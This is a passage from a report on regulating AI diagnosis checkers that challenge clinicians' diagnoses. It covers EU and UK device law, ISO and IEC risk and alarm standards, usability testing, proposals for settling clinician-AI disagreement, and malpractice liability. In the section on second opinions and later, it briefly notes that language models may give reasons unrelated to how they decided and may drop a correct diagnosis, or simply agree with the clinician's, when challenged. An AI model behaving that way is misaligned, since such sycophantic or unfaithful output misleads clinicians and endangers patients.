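Article 14, on human oversight, could still change for devices before it applies. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where it will limit AI Act duties because product laws already give equivalent protection, and human oversight is among the duties it may limit. Device law would be a poor substitute here because it requires safe and usable design but, as the Medical Device Coordination Group acknowledges, does not explicitly address risks specific to AI.

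### The proposed change to Rule 11

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a wider revision of device law, after an evaluation found that the current rules cause unnecessary costs and delay patients' access to devices (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026, *Medical devices simplifying the rules*). One part would have moved medical devices to a different section of the AI Act's annex. The high-risk requirements would then have applied to them only if the Commission adopted further rules applying them, according to *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. The firm thought this might be good news for manufacturers, because device law already regulates their software. Parliament and the member states rejected the move in May 2026, according to an update from another law firm, Gleiss Lutz, and the July regulation moved only machinery.

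The proposal would also rewrite Rule 11, and lawyers disagree about how much this would change. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) predicts that some software would move to a lower class and no longer need a notified body. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* calls the changes modest and predicts that almost all medical software would remain in class IIa or above.

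The difference also matters under the AI Act, because software that dropped to class I would leave the Act's high-risk category, according to an analysis on LexBlog. A checker for slow conditions such as anaemia would have the best chance of dropping to class I, while one that names embolism would have a poor chance under any rule based on the harm a wrong decision could do. The same analysis predicted that no changes would take effect before the end of 2026, so for now companies have to plan around the existing Rule 11.

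### The United Kingdom

Neither Rule 11 nor the AI Act applies in Great Britain, where device law still rests on regulations from 2002. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also starts from the intended purpose, which it interprets as broadly as possible, from the position of an objective observer, according to NHS guidance. Calling a checker a "documentation aid" would therefore achieve little if its messages named diseases that the clinician might have missed. MHRA's *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* asks for a description of the software's inputs and outputs, the medical condition, the place in the clinical workflow and the action expected of the user. To describe that action, a company would have to decide whether a challenge is meant to prompt a second look, a scan or a change of treatment. The NHS guidance adds that an intended purpose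 is probably unsuitable if the developer can't produce clinical evidence for it.

### The same product in the United States and Europe

The EU and the United States differ most on the version that lists several alternatives. In the United States, a company could probably sell it for non-urgent conditions without FDA review if clinicians can check the basis for each suggestion. In the EU, the company would probably need clinical evidence and a notified body's approval, and the AI Act's high-risk duties would apply from 2028.

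US and EU law are much closer on the message "Consider pulmonary embolism". It would make the software a medical device under both, probably in class II in the United States and class IIb in the EU. Both let a company rely on its product's equivalence to an existing device, but Solicitors Journal describes the European conditions as hard to meet.

An American company has a strong regulatory incentive to reword a challenge as a list. A European company needs a notified body for either version, and the list only moves its product from class IIb to class IIa, so it is freer to choose the wording that works best for clinicians.

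## Device standards on risk, usability and alarms

US and European device laws require manufacturers to control their products' risks, but most of the practical methods for doing so come from technical standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the main ones. None of the standards discussed here appears to address software that contradicts its user, so a company building a diagnosis checker must work out how the general rules apply.

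### Risk management under ISO 14971

ISO 14971, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation as one in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. When a diagnosis checker wrongly challenges a correct diagnosis, the challenge is a hazard. The hazardous situation begins when a clinician acts on it, and harm follows if, for example, a patient with severe pneumonia then goes without antibiotics. ISO confirmed this edition as current in 2025.

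The British Standards Institution (BSI) explains in *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971* that manufacturers must consider three kinds of risk control in a fixed order. Inherently safe design comes first because it prevents the hazardous situation from arising. Protective measures, which include alarms, come second. Information such as warnings and training comes last, so a company can't deal with false challenges just by mentioning them in the manual. The company must also verify that each control works and creates no new risk. If a risk is still too high and further reduction isn't practicable, the company can try to show that the benefits outweigh it. If it can't, it has to change the product, narrow its intended use or abandon it.

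ISO 14971 requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not set the levels.

It also fits a checker a little awkwardly, because the checker doesn't create the clinician's original mistake, and its benefit comes from correcting that mistake. A patient whose doctor ignores a correct challenge is usually no worse off than without the software. But the company needs the benefit of corrected mistakes to outweigh the harm from false challenges, so its risk analysis has to include how often clinicians act on correct ones.

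### Guidance on machine learning that stops short of language models

Two guides explain how to apply ISO 14971 to machine learning. BSI published the first, *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023), jointly with its American counterpart for medical devices, the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), under the number 34971. It contains recommendations, not requirements, and does not change the ISO 14971 process. It warns that software can learn a coincidence instead of a cause, and gives the example of a program that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A checker that learned to flag a possible embolism whenever a doctor had ordered a chest scan would make the same kind of mistake.

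ISO (2026) published the second guide, ISO/TS 24971-2, in June 2026, and its scope excludes devices that use LLMs or generative AI. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) calls this exclusion "conceptually leaky", since LLMs meet the guide's own definition of machine learning. It is also unclear whether the exclusion covers an LLM that can only choose between fixed outputs, such as "challenge" and "no challenge". The earlier guide's scope has no such exclusion, but Pat Baird, who worked on both guides, says in Schmitt's *Data Bias in AI/ML-Enabled MedTech Takes Center Stage* (2024) that generative AI "really wasn't around so much" when the committee wrote it. ISO 14971 itself applies to all medical devices, so the maker of an LLM-based checker has the same duties as other manufacturers but less guidance on how to meet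 them.

Much of the advice is still worth borrowing. ISO's *Medical devices*, an August 2025 draft of the second guide, recommends judging a risk by its severity alone if nobody can estimate its probability. An untreated embolism can kill, so a company with no data on how clinicians respond when its software challenges their diagnosis would have to rank every sequence of events that ends in one among the most severe risks. This gives the company a strong incentive to collect the data.

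ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), a later draft, recommends setting performance criteria at the start of development so that test results don't influence them. For software that checks diagnoses, the criteria could include the minimum share of its challenges that must be correct and the maximum share of correct diagnoses it may challenge.

The 2025 draft also describes a test for demographic bias, in which the manufacturer changes only a patient's race, age or gender and checks whether the software's diagnosis changes. The same method could show whether a model copies the clinician's diagnosis. The manufacturer would change only the clinician's recorded diagnosis, for example from pneumonia to embolism, and check whether the model's list of diagnoses, which is meant to be independent, also changed.

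The 2025 draft and NSF's summary of the hazards in the published guide both mention over-trust, but neither the summary nor the draft's advice on residual risk mentions the risk that a user rejects a correct output. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also omits this risk.

### Alarms, advisories and nuisance signals

IEC 60601-1-8 covers alarm systems in medical electrical equipment such as ventilators and infusion pumps. The base text is IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2006), amended in 2012 and 2020. The standard mostly doesn't cover standalone software. According to Johner Institute, a consultancy for device manufacturers, it does cover software that is part of a larger alarm system, such as a central station that displays alarms from bedside monitors. The institute also recommends that companies whose software forwards such alarms to phones take the standard into account. A checker that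 reads the medical record and shows its messages there would be out of scope, but one that also relayed alarms from a heart monitor might be covered.

The definitions are useful even for a product outside the standard's scope. IEC's *Amendment 2* (2020) distinguishes alarm conditions from advisories, which give context and are not meant to control a risk. A notice that a normal laboratory result has arrived is an advisory, but a notice of a result that needs immediate action is an alarm condition. The word "alert" covers both, so a company can't determine a notice's category by calling it an alert. The prompt "Consider pulmonary embolism" would be an alarm condition because the company intends it to prevent harm.

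The amendment also links an alarm's priority to what the user should do about current work. The examples in the last column are not from the standard.

| Priority | Expected effect on the user's work | Possible challenge |
|---|---|---|
| High | Interrupt it now | Signs of embolism in a patient with falling blood pressure |
| Medium | Re-plan it promptly | Recorded pneumonia and a swollen leg in a stable patient |
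| Low | Plan for later | Anaemia that the recorded diagnosis does not explain |

An alarm is "clinically actionable" if a panel of experts would agree that, to prevent harm, someone has to act within the time the alarm's priority implies. Examining the patient counts as acting. If the swelling comes from an old knee injury, the challenge is false, but a panel might still agree that somebody needed to look at the leg. The panel should not judge the same challenge actionable if the doctor has already ordered a scan for embolism, because under the amendment an alarm is nonactionable if it reports something the user already knows. A checker should therefore look for the order before it issues the challenge.

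A "nuisance alarm signal" is one that a panel would judge to do more harm than the resulting action does good. The first section's formula for net corrections is meant to measure something similar. According to the amendment, such signals can lead users to take inappropriate action and contribute to alert fatigue. The panel's verdict could depend on who is on it, since the physicians who rated diagnoses in the Kenyan rollout agreed with one another only modestly.

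Under the rules for networked alarms, a system meant to guarantee delivery of alarms must warn users when communication fails. One that can't guarantee delivery must carry a notice not to rely on it for them. In Kenya, where red alerts did not display reliably during the early weeks of Penda's rollout, a checker built to the first rule would have warned clinicians that something was wrong.

### England's two standards for health software

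England has separate clinical safety standards for health IT. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes both standards as mandatory and names clinical decision support as an example of what they cover. A tool that challenges a working diagnosis therefore seems to fall under them, whether or not it is legally a medical device.

DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, which must appoint a clinical safety officer and keep safety documentation. On its *Clinical Safety* page, NHS England asks suppliers for a hazard log that tracks each hazard from detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring. DCB0160 requires the hospital or practice to do its own risk assessment before using the software. This assessment is particularly important for a checker, because the manufacturer doesn't know how many other alerts a ward already receives,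 how common embolism is among its patients, or who could answer an escalated challenge overnight.

The current versions date from 2018, according to NHS England, so they predate LLM-based tools. A consultation on revising them, prompted partly by the growing use of AI in clinical decisions, closed on 11 September 2026.

### A risk analysis for the pneumonia case

The table applies ISO 14971's method to the checker that challenges a recorded diagnosis of pneumonia in a patient with a swollen leg and a fast pulse. It traces four hazards from cause to harm.

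| Hazard | Sequence of events | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| False challenge accepted | The patient has pneumonia and an old knee injury. The clinician switches to embolism and stops the antibiotic. | Worsening infection, or bleeding caused by an anticoagulant |
| Right challenge ignored | The patient has a clot. The clinician closes the message without examining the leg. | Collapse or death from embolism |
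| Missing challenge read as approval | Nobody recorded the swollen leg, so no message appears. The clinician takes this as support for pneumonia and stops looking. | Collapse or death from embolism |
| Too many challenges | Clinicians see so many weak challenges that they start closing them unread. The next one is right. | Collapse or death from embolism |

The imaginary clinic in the first section, where 100 of every 1,000 diagnoses were wrong, gives a rough idea of scale. Clinicians there abandoned nine correct diagnoses after false challenges and ignored 30 correct challenges. The checker missed another 40 wrong diagnoses. These are the largest group, but the checker did harm only where the lack of a message changed what the clinician did. It caused all nine abandonments. The fourth hazard has no separate count because it increases the number of correct challenges that clinicians ignore.

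The next table proposes controls in ISO 14971's order.

| Hazard | Safer design | Protective measure | Information for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| False challenge accepted | Suggest a test, and provide no button that replaces the diagnosis or stops treatment | A second model reviews each challenge and blocks weak ones | "Pneumonia treatment can continue while you test for a clot" |
| Right challenge ignored | Show the nurse's note about the leg, before the clinician has told the patient the plan | Pass an unanswered challenge to a senior colleague | Training with real cases in which a challenge was right |
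| Missing challenge read as approval | No green tick | Report when the check did not run or the record lacks a leg examination | A list of the conditions the checker looks for |
| Too many challenges | Require a specific unexplained finding, and challenge once unless new results arrive | Stop showing challenges if the share that are right falls below a preset limit | Monthly figures for the hospital on right and false challenges |

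Suggesting a test is the most valuable of these controls, because a clinician who accepts a mistaken challenge then orders an unnecessary scan instead of stopping a drug the patient needs.

Removing the green tick could leave clinicians waiting for a possible warning, as happened at Penda when there was no tick. A neutral line such as "Clot check finished" would show them that they can move on, though some would probably still read it as approval.

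The IEC amendment distinguishes between a user accepting responsibility for an alarm, a user rejecting it, and nobody responding in time. For a diagnostic challenge, accepting responsibility would mean agreeing to look into it, without conceding that the diagnosis is wrong. The checker could then escalate only the challenges that nobody had answered in time, and a doctor who had examined the leg and rejected the challenge would not be alerted about it again.

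### When one control weakens another

ISO 14971's requirement to check whether risk controls create new risks is especially relevant here because several of these controls work against one another. Escalation reduces ignored challenges but adds messages, while stricter triggers reduce messages but leave more wrong diagnoses unchallenged.

Suppose the company in the first section's example raises its threshold, so that false challenges fall from 90 to 45 per 1,000 diagnoses and correct ones from 60 to 45. Half of the challenges are now correct, up from 40%. But 55 wrong diagnoses go unchallenged instead of 40, and if clinicians respond as before, net corrections drop from 21 to 18. The change increases net corrections only if clinicians take the rarer challenges more seriously. If they accepted 60% of the correct ones instead of half, net corrections would rise to about 22. The company can't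 tell whether clinicians will respond differently without watching them use the product.

### A usability test with false challenges

IEC 62366-1, first published in 2015 and amended in 2020, covers usability engineering, the work of designing and testing a product so that people can use it safely. Manufacturers have to describe the intended users and settings, identify the mistakes users could make, and test the finished design in the situations where a mistake could cause harm. The 2025 ISO draft recommends this kind of evaluation to check that risk controls work, and the Johner Institute recommends it to check that alarms work.

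A test of the checker could use 12 simulated patients whose true diagnoses the researchers know. Participants would read each record, order whatever they wanted, and enter a working diagnosis and a treatment plan. The software would then challenge about half of the wrong diagnoses and half of the right ones, and show nothing for the others. The wrong diagnoses must be the participants' own, because people may find it easier to give up a mistake a researcher assigned them, so the cases must be hard enough that many participants get them wrong at first.

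The researchers would count changes from a wrong diagnosis to a right one separately from changes in the other direction. They would also record whether participants opened the nurse's entry about the leg, whether they stopped the antibiotic, and how long they took. In cases where the checker raised no challenge, the researchers would see whether participants searched less thoroughly than those working without it. A comparison group should see only a neutral request to review the diagnosis, since some people change their minds on a second look whatever the software tells them. Interviews afterwards could reveal why a participant accepted the checker's challenge.

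Such a test would expose the first three hazards fairly well. The fourth is hard to reproduce in an afternoon. The researchers could show a run of weak challenges before a correct one, but alert fatigue can build over weeks, and participants who know someone is watching will read more carefully than a tired doctor at the end of a shift. Challenges would also be far more frequent than in the example clinic, where they followed 15% of diagnoses.

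The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users for the final test. If both doctors and nurses used the checker, that would mean at least 30 people. Under the guidance, the manufacturer chooses the number of cases but has to cover the tasks in which an error could cause serious harm.

Testing with 15 people is enough to find common problems. If one user in five misreads the display, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 15 will do so. Estimating how often a problem occurs takes far more data. Suppose each participant sees three false challenges, 45 in all, and they give in to about a tenth of them. Even if each response were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 22%. In the first section's clinic, net corrections per 1,000 diagnoses would be 26 at the low end of that range and 10 at the high end.

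A test this size is too small to detect rare harms reliably. If one false challenge in 1,000 led a clinician to make a fatal change of treatment, a test with 45 false challenges would have a 4% chance of revealing it, and the company would need about 3,000 false challenges for a 95% chance. Only monitoring in real use is likely to supply that many, so hospitals would still need to keep records of challenges, responses and final diagnoses after launch.

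### How often a challenge has to be right

None of these standards sets a minimum share of challenges that must be right. Johner Institute points out that even IEC 60601-1-8, which deals with nothing but alarms, does not specify how accurate they have to be. A single figure would be hard to defend, because the break-even point depends on how clinicians respond and on what is at stake:

minimum share right = b·H / (a·B + b·H)

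As before, a is the uptake of right challenges and b is the uptake of false ones. B is the benefit of correcting a wrong diagnosis, and H is the harm of abandoning a right one.

| Situation | a | b | B compared with H | Minimum share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First section's example | 50% | 10% | Equal | 17% |
| Missed disease is much more dangerous | 50% | 10% | Five times as large | 4% |
| Clinicians give in more easily | 50% | 33% | Equal | 40% |

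These minimums are too low for practical use because they leave out clinicians' time, extra scans and alert fatigue. But they show why a limit suited to missed embolisms could be badly wrong for another pair of diseases, or for the same pair in a hospital where staff defer to software more readily.

The standards specify how a manufacturer must reach its figure. It must set criteria for acceptable risk, try design changes before relying on warnings, test the controls with users and keep monitoring the product after sale. A company could do all of this with a checker that is right 10% of the time or 60% of the time, so a hospital could not use the standards alone to choose between the two.

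## Proposals for settling a disagreement, and who is liable

A clinician may consider a challenge and still believe the working diagnosis. Regulations and standards let the clinician decide whether to keep it but give little guidance on how to decide. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several ways to handle the disagreement. If the patient is harmed, a court may have to judge whether the clinician was negligent, and that prospect could affect how freely clinicians reject challenges.

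### Calling a second doctor

*Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (Kempt and Nagel, 2021) proposes a "rule of disagreement". The physician in charge makes a diagnosis, and the software then gives its own. If the two agree, no further step is needed, but if they conflict, another physician has to give a second opinion.

The argument starts from how doctors disagree with each other. Two doctors with the same evidence and comparable training are epistemic peers, so neither can be presumed more likely to be right. On one common philosophical view, each should become less confident on learning that a peer disagrees. They can then exchange reasons. One might point to the patient's swollen leg and the other to an old knee injury, and they either reach agreement or decide what further evidence they need. The physician in charge has to justify rejecting the colleague's view, and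 the colleague has to defend it.

Kempt and Nagel argue that software can't be a peer in this sense, even if it is more accurate than the physician. It works from correlations in data, and the usual methods of explaining its output only help a doctor read reasons into it. It doesn't respond to the doctor's reasons, and adjusting its settings until it agrees would defeat the purpose of having a check. It also can't take responsibility for a mistake. The burden of proof therefore shifts to the physician, who isn't allowed to ignore the software, can't argue with it and must answer for the result.

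Their analogy is a reliable colleague who gives a conflicting second opinion and then dies before anyone can discuss it. The physician should not simply adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer answer for it. By the same reasoning, the rule requires a second doctor even when the physician is inclined to accept the software's diagnosis.

Part of this argument is out of date, because a large language model can cite the swollen leg and respond when the clinician mentions the knee. However, the reasons it gives may not reflect how it reached its answer, and some models abandon a correct diagnosis as soon as a clinician disagrees. The point about responsibility still holds, because a model can't be held responsible for a death, however good its arguments are.

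The rule would also take a lot of doctors' time. In the first section's clinic with a 10% error rate, the checker issued 150 challenges per 1,000 diagnoses. At ten minutes each, the second opinions would take 25 hours. Second opinions would help only if the second doctor judged the disputes better than the first, who already responded correctly to 111 of the 150 challenges (74%). If the second doctor's view decided the matter and was right 80% of the time, net corrections would rise from 21 to 30. At 70%, they would fall to 15. The checker would leave another 40 wrong diagnoses unchallenged, and those would get no second opinion under the rule.

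A colleague on the ward could look at the leg of the patient with recorded pneumonia within minutes, but at night there may be no colleague. Kempt and Nagel make an exception for places with no doctors, where laypeople might use diagnostic software, because the need for care there outweighs concerns about responsibility. Similar reasoning would allow a lone night doctor to act without a second opinion, but the doctor would still have to decide which diagnosis to act on. Phoning a specialist elsewhere might satisfy the rule, but a scan would be more useful.

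### Disagreements a doctor can reason about

A companion paper, *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor* (Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel, 2022), first separates disagreements from errors. If the clinician never read the nurse's note about the leg, the conflict comes from the clinician's mistake. If the software read "no leg swelling" as swelling, it comes from a malfunction. In either case, the side without the error should prevail. A true disagreement remains when both sides have reasonable evidence, as when the leg is swollen but the patient also has an old knee injury. The paper also includes cases in which both sides are wrong.

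A disagreement is "meaningful" only if the physician can see how the evidence supports the software's suggestion. The suggestion has to be reasonable enough to deserve consideration, and the physician needs reasons for rejecting it, not just a willingness to take responsibility. But the physician must be able to make the final decision and has a "prerogative to be wrong", because nobody else in the dispute can answer for that decision.

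Kempt and colleagues fear that physicians without this freedom might stop proposing rare diagnoses that software is likely to contradict, or might wait for the software's answer and adopt it to avoid conflict.

The message "Pneumonia does not explain the swollen leg. Consider pulmonary embolism" seems to meet the condition, because the clinician can check the leg and judge the argument. An unexplained "embolism risk: high" would not meet it. This approach also works better at night than the rule of disagreement, because a doctor working alone can examine the leg, decide and record the reason.

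The approach is less helpful for sorting errors from disagreements. A doctor who is sure the software has malfunctioned may be the one making the mistake, and often only a later test will show which it was. The approach also does not remove the burden on the physician. The paper's conclusion states that the approach does not shift the burden of justification, but an earlier passage accepts that it does so on ethical grounds. In the example clinic, doctors would have to justify rejecting 111 challenges per 1,000 diagnoses.

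Kempt and colleagues also distinguish responsibility from blame. A physician who consulted the software and agreed with it remains responsible for a wrong diagnosis but may deserve less blame. This could encourage physicians to seek the software's agreement to protect themselves, and a model that is given the working diagnosis may agree with it too readily.

### Objections to any single rule

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, criticise three general policies: deferring to the software, overruling it and asking a second doctor. Their invented case is a 75-year-old with a small pulmonary embolism, kidney disease and a history of gut bleeding. The software recommends a full dose of anticoagulants, but the doctor prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. The diagnosis is not in dispute, so the case tests the policies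 on a treatment decision.

They argue that deferring to the software gives too much weight to its accuracy and too little to what the doctor learns from the patient. They also think many claims that AI outperforms doctors are inflated. Microsoft's results on complex cases weaken that objection, but a doctor may still know something that isn't in the record, such as that the patient's leg has been swollen since a fall.

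Overruling has the opposite problem: a hospital could lose the benefit of good software, because many guidelines require that humans be able to override AI but don't specify when they should. Pozzi and colleagues cite as an example a 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, a British theme park, where five people were seriously injured after a person overruled a computerised safety system. They note that there is little research on similar harm in medicine. A closer parallel is the correct TREWS sepsis alerts that clinicians dismissed.

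A second opinion takes time that a patient with an embolism may not have. The second doctor might also propose a third option, and the physician in charge would then face more disagreement. Pozzi and colleagues add that Kempt and Nagel's rule treats agreement between the doctor and the software as safe, although both can be wrong.

They propose identifying the source of a disagreement before trying to resolve it. The table applies their distinctions to the pneumonia case, and the responses in its last column are inferences.

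| Source of disagreement | Example | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Different evidence | The software has no record of the old knee injury | Add the injury and run the check again |
| Different weight given to the same evidence | Both have the knee injury, but only the clinician thinks it explains the swelling | Examine the leg and test for a clot |
| Different values | A clot is unlikely, and the patient wants to avoid the radiation of a scan | Discuss the risks with the patient |

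Pozzi and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not have one standard procedure for every disagreement. They value the chance for a disagreement to partly change a decision. In the case they discuss, the doctor might compromise on a short course of anticoagulants. For the pneumonia patient, the nearest equivalent would be to continue the antibiotics while testing for a clot.

The objection to a universal rule is convincing, but a tired doctor working alone at 3 a.m. may not have time to work out the cause of a disagreement. A hospital could set a default for that doctor, such as examining the leg, checking for missing facts and ordering a test if a clot is still plausible. The doctor could depart from the default and record why.

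### Showing evidence for and against

Another group of proposals would change the message itself. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts ordinary "recommend and defend" software, which gives an answer and then justifies it, with evaluative AI. This idea from the computer scientist Tim Miller (not the Perry Miller who built ATTENDING) is for software to present evidence for and against several hypotheses and leave the conclusion to the user. For the pneumonia patient, the display might read:

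- **Pneumonia:** explains the pain and the fast pulse, but not the swollen leg.
- **Pulmonary embolism:** explains all three, though an old knee injury could also account for the leg.
- **Not recorded:** how long the leg has been swollen.

In *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) make a related case for software that prompts doctors to consider overlooked evidence and competing hypotheses. The software could also show how the patient's likely course depends on an unknown fact, such as a test result. That would help here by showing the clinician what a scan could change.

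*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026) describes how to build such a tool. The tool links symptoms, diagnoses and treatments in a network in which each item can support or count against others. A clinician who disagrees can change the weight of a piece of evidence or add a new one. This partly answers the complaint that software doesn't respond to reasons, but Kempt and Nagel's warning about adjusting settings applies here. A clinician convinced of pneumonia could keep reducing the weight of the swollen leg until pneumonia ranked first. Saving the original assessment would at least make the change visible.

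In *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza give the clinician the role of a judge. In one version of their design, a single system argues for two competing diagnoses. In the other, two systems argue for one each. They were still collecting data when they described their experiment. Every participant diagnoses five cases with a single recommendation and then five with competing arguments, so any improvement could partly come from practice. The format would also be a problem in a diagnosis checker, because software that argued persuasively for a second diagnosis in every patient with pneumonia would in effect issue a false challenge to nearly all the correct diagnoses.

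These designs don't need a colleague, so they would still work at night, but a rushed doctor might not read both sides. It is also unclear whether leaving out a recommendation improves decisions. In the experiment in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), information alone did not significantly improve medical providers' decisions compared with no AI.

### How a logged challenge becomes evidence

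A patient who sues for malpractice in the United States or Germany generally has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that breach depends mainly on what a competent doctor would have done in the circumstances. American juries usually decide this after hearing experts hired by each side, while German judges rely heavily on court-appointed experts.

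Suppose the patient did have a clot, the doctor closed the checker's message at 2.10 a.m., and the patient collapsed at six. Without the checker, the patient's lawyer would have to argue that the doctor should have thought of embolism unprompted. With it, the log would record that the doctor received a warning naming the disease and the finding that suggested it, and could also record that the doctor closed the message after two seconds.

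A log can help the doctor too. An entry such as "Leg examined, swelling unchanged since knee surgery" is evidence of a considered decision, even if the decision was wrong. Deleting the logs to protect clinicians would also make the software harder to evaluate.

Lawsuits give a distorted picture of how often clinicians are wrong to reject a challenge. In the example clinic, clinicians rejected 111 challenges per 1,000 diagnoses and were right to reject 81 of them. A patient harmed by a missed diagnosis could sue only over one of the other 30, so juries would see only cases in which the software was right.

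### What mock jurors decided

Most malpractice cases settle privately or take years, so researchers have used hypothetical cases to study liability. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. They considered two lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed chest abnormality in a patient who later died. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the cases, which differed in whether the radiologist used AI, what the AI found and whether participants learned its error rate.

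| Brain bleed case | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Radiologist missed the bleed, no AI | 56% |
| AI also missed it | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often it misses abnormalities | About 33% |
| AI found it | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but jurors were much harsher when AI had found the bleed. Part of this difference is reasonable, because a doctor who was correctly warned has less excuse for missing the problem. But the researchers suspect that people also overestimate how reliable AI is. Brown University reports that jurors were more sympathetic to radiologists when they knew the AI's error rates.

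For a diagnosis checker, the relevant error rate is the share of challenges that are false. In the example clinic, 60% of the checker's challenges were false, and a jury that learned this might view a clinician's decision to reject one differently. A hospital that tracks this figure could therefore help its clinicians defend themselves.

A follow-up tested whether reading the scan twice would also help. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 mock jurors considered two versions of the brain bleed case, with AI finding the bleed in both. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after AI had flagged it, nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. When the radiologist read it before and after seeing the AI's result, 53% did. That is close to the 56% who sided with the patient in the first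 experiment when there was no AI, though the samples and questions differed.

This is encouraging for a diagnosis checker, which responds only after the clinician has reached a diagnosis. A clinician who re-examined the leg after reading the checker's message, rather than just closing it, and recorded the result would have something like a second reading to show the court.

Both experiments asked people to judge a short written case. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) adds that the patient received a clot-dissolving drug after the bleed was missed and suffered irreversible injury. Real jurors hear experts and discuss the case with each other, so these percentages don't predict verdicts. They are better evidence of how the software's finding changes people's judgement.

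Whether the software recommended standard care also seems to affect how reasonable people judge a physician's decision to be. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated and extended an American experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, using a lawsuit over a chemotherapy dose. When the software recommended the standard dose, American adults rated accepting it at 5.45 on a seven-point scale of reasonableness and rejecting it at 4.74. German physicians gave 6.03 and 5.31. When the software recommended a non-standard dose, people judged accepting and rejecting it about equally reasonable.

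If these results carry over to diagnosis, rejecting a challenge would be riskiest when the challenge recommends what most doctors would do anyway. For example, most doctors would probably investigate a swollen leg in a patient with sharp chest pain.

### Tests ordered for protection

Grayson Baird, a co-author of the follow-up, describes the incentive this creates: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." According to Penn State, Baird expects patients to face follow-up tests, discomfort and anxiety as a result. The experiments measured jurors' judgements, so they do not show how many extra tests doctors would order.

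The number of needless scans could be large. If every challenge in the example clinic named embolism and doctors always ordered a scan to protect themselves, at least 90 of the 150 scans would go to patients whose original diagnosis was right. Some of these scans would still be sensible, because a doctor can't know the result in advance. A scan is needless when the doctor has examined the leg and found a convincing explanation, but orders the scan anyway only because the log shows a warning.

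Such a checker might look successful in a hospital's statistics, because clinicians would act on nearly every challenge and find more clots. But the statistics would not show which tests they had ordered out of fear.

### Override protections and their limits

Malpractice law already applies to a doctor who rejects the software's challenge, but it is less certain how courts will treat the warning itself. *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024) found that signals from past software cases "remain somewhat faint". Doctors are now asking to be shielded from liability for AI mistakes (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*).

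Several recent measures concern a clinician's freedom to disagree with software.

| Measure | Main provision | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2575 | No retaliation against health workers who override AI | Vetoed on 30 September 2026 |
| US Right to Override Act | A way to override AI, and no retaliation for using it | Introduced in October 2025, not law |
| Utah's draft on clinical AI | A clinician's decision before an assistive tool's suggestion leads to action | Draft for the 2027 session |
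| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Systems that let people disregard their output | Law, but applies to medical devices from August 2028 |

California came closest to adopting specific protections for clinicians who disagree with an algorithm. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that the governor vetoed them but signed another bill, AB 1979, which keeps professional judgement with clinicians.

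The federal bill, U.S. Congress' *Right to Override Act* (2025), went to the Senate health committee and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027. It would limit the sharing of data that identify clinicians who override software, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2997 (119th) Bill Overview*. But the logs could still be disclosed in malpractice cases, according to congress.wiki's *Right to Override Act*, so a nurse or doctor who rejects a challenge could keep their job and still have the log used against them in court.

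Utah's draft would classify a diagnosis checker as "assistive" because the checker suggests a diagnosis and leaves the decision to a clinician. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft offers no protection from malpractice claims.

According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the state's vetoed bill would also have prevented developers and users of AI from escaping liability by arguing that a health worker's failure to override the AI was the real cause of the harm. This would have mattered if a false challenge led a doctor to stop antibiotics that a patient with pneumonia needed. It would have done little for a doctor who rejected a correct challenge, because the software's output would not have caused the harm.
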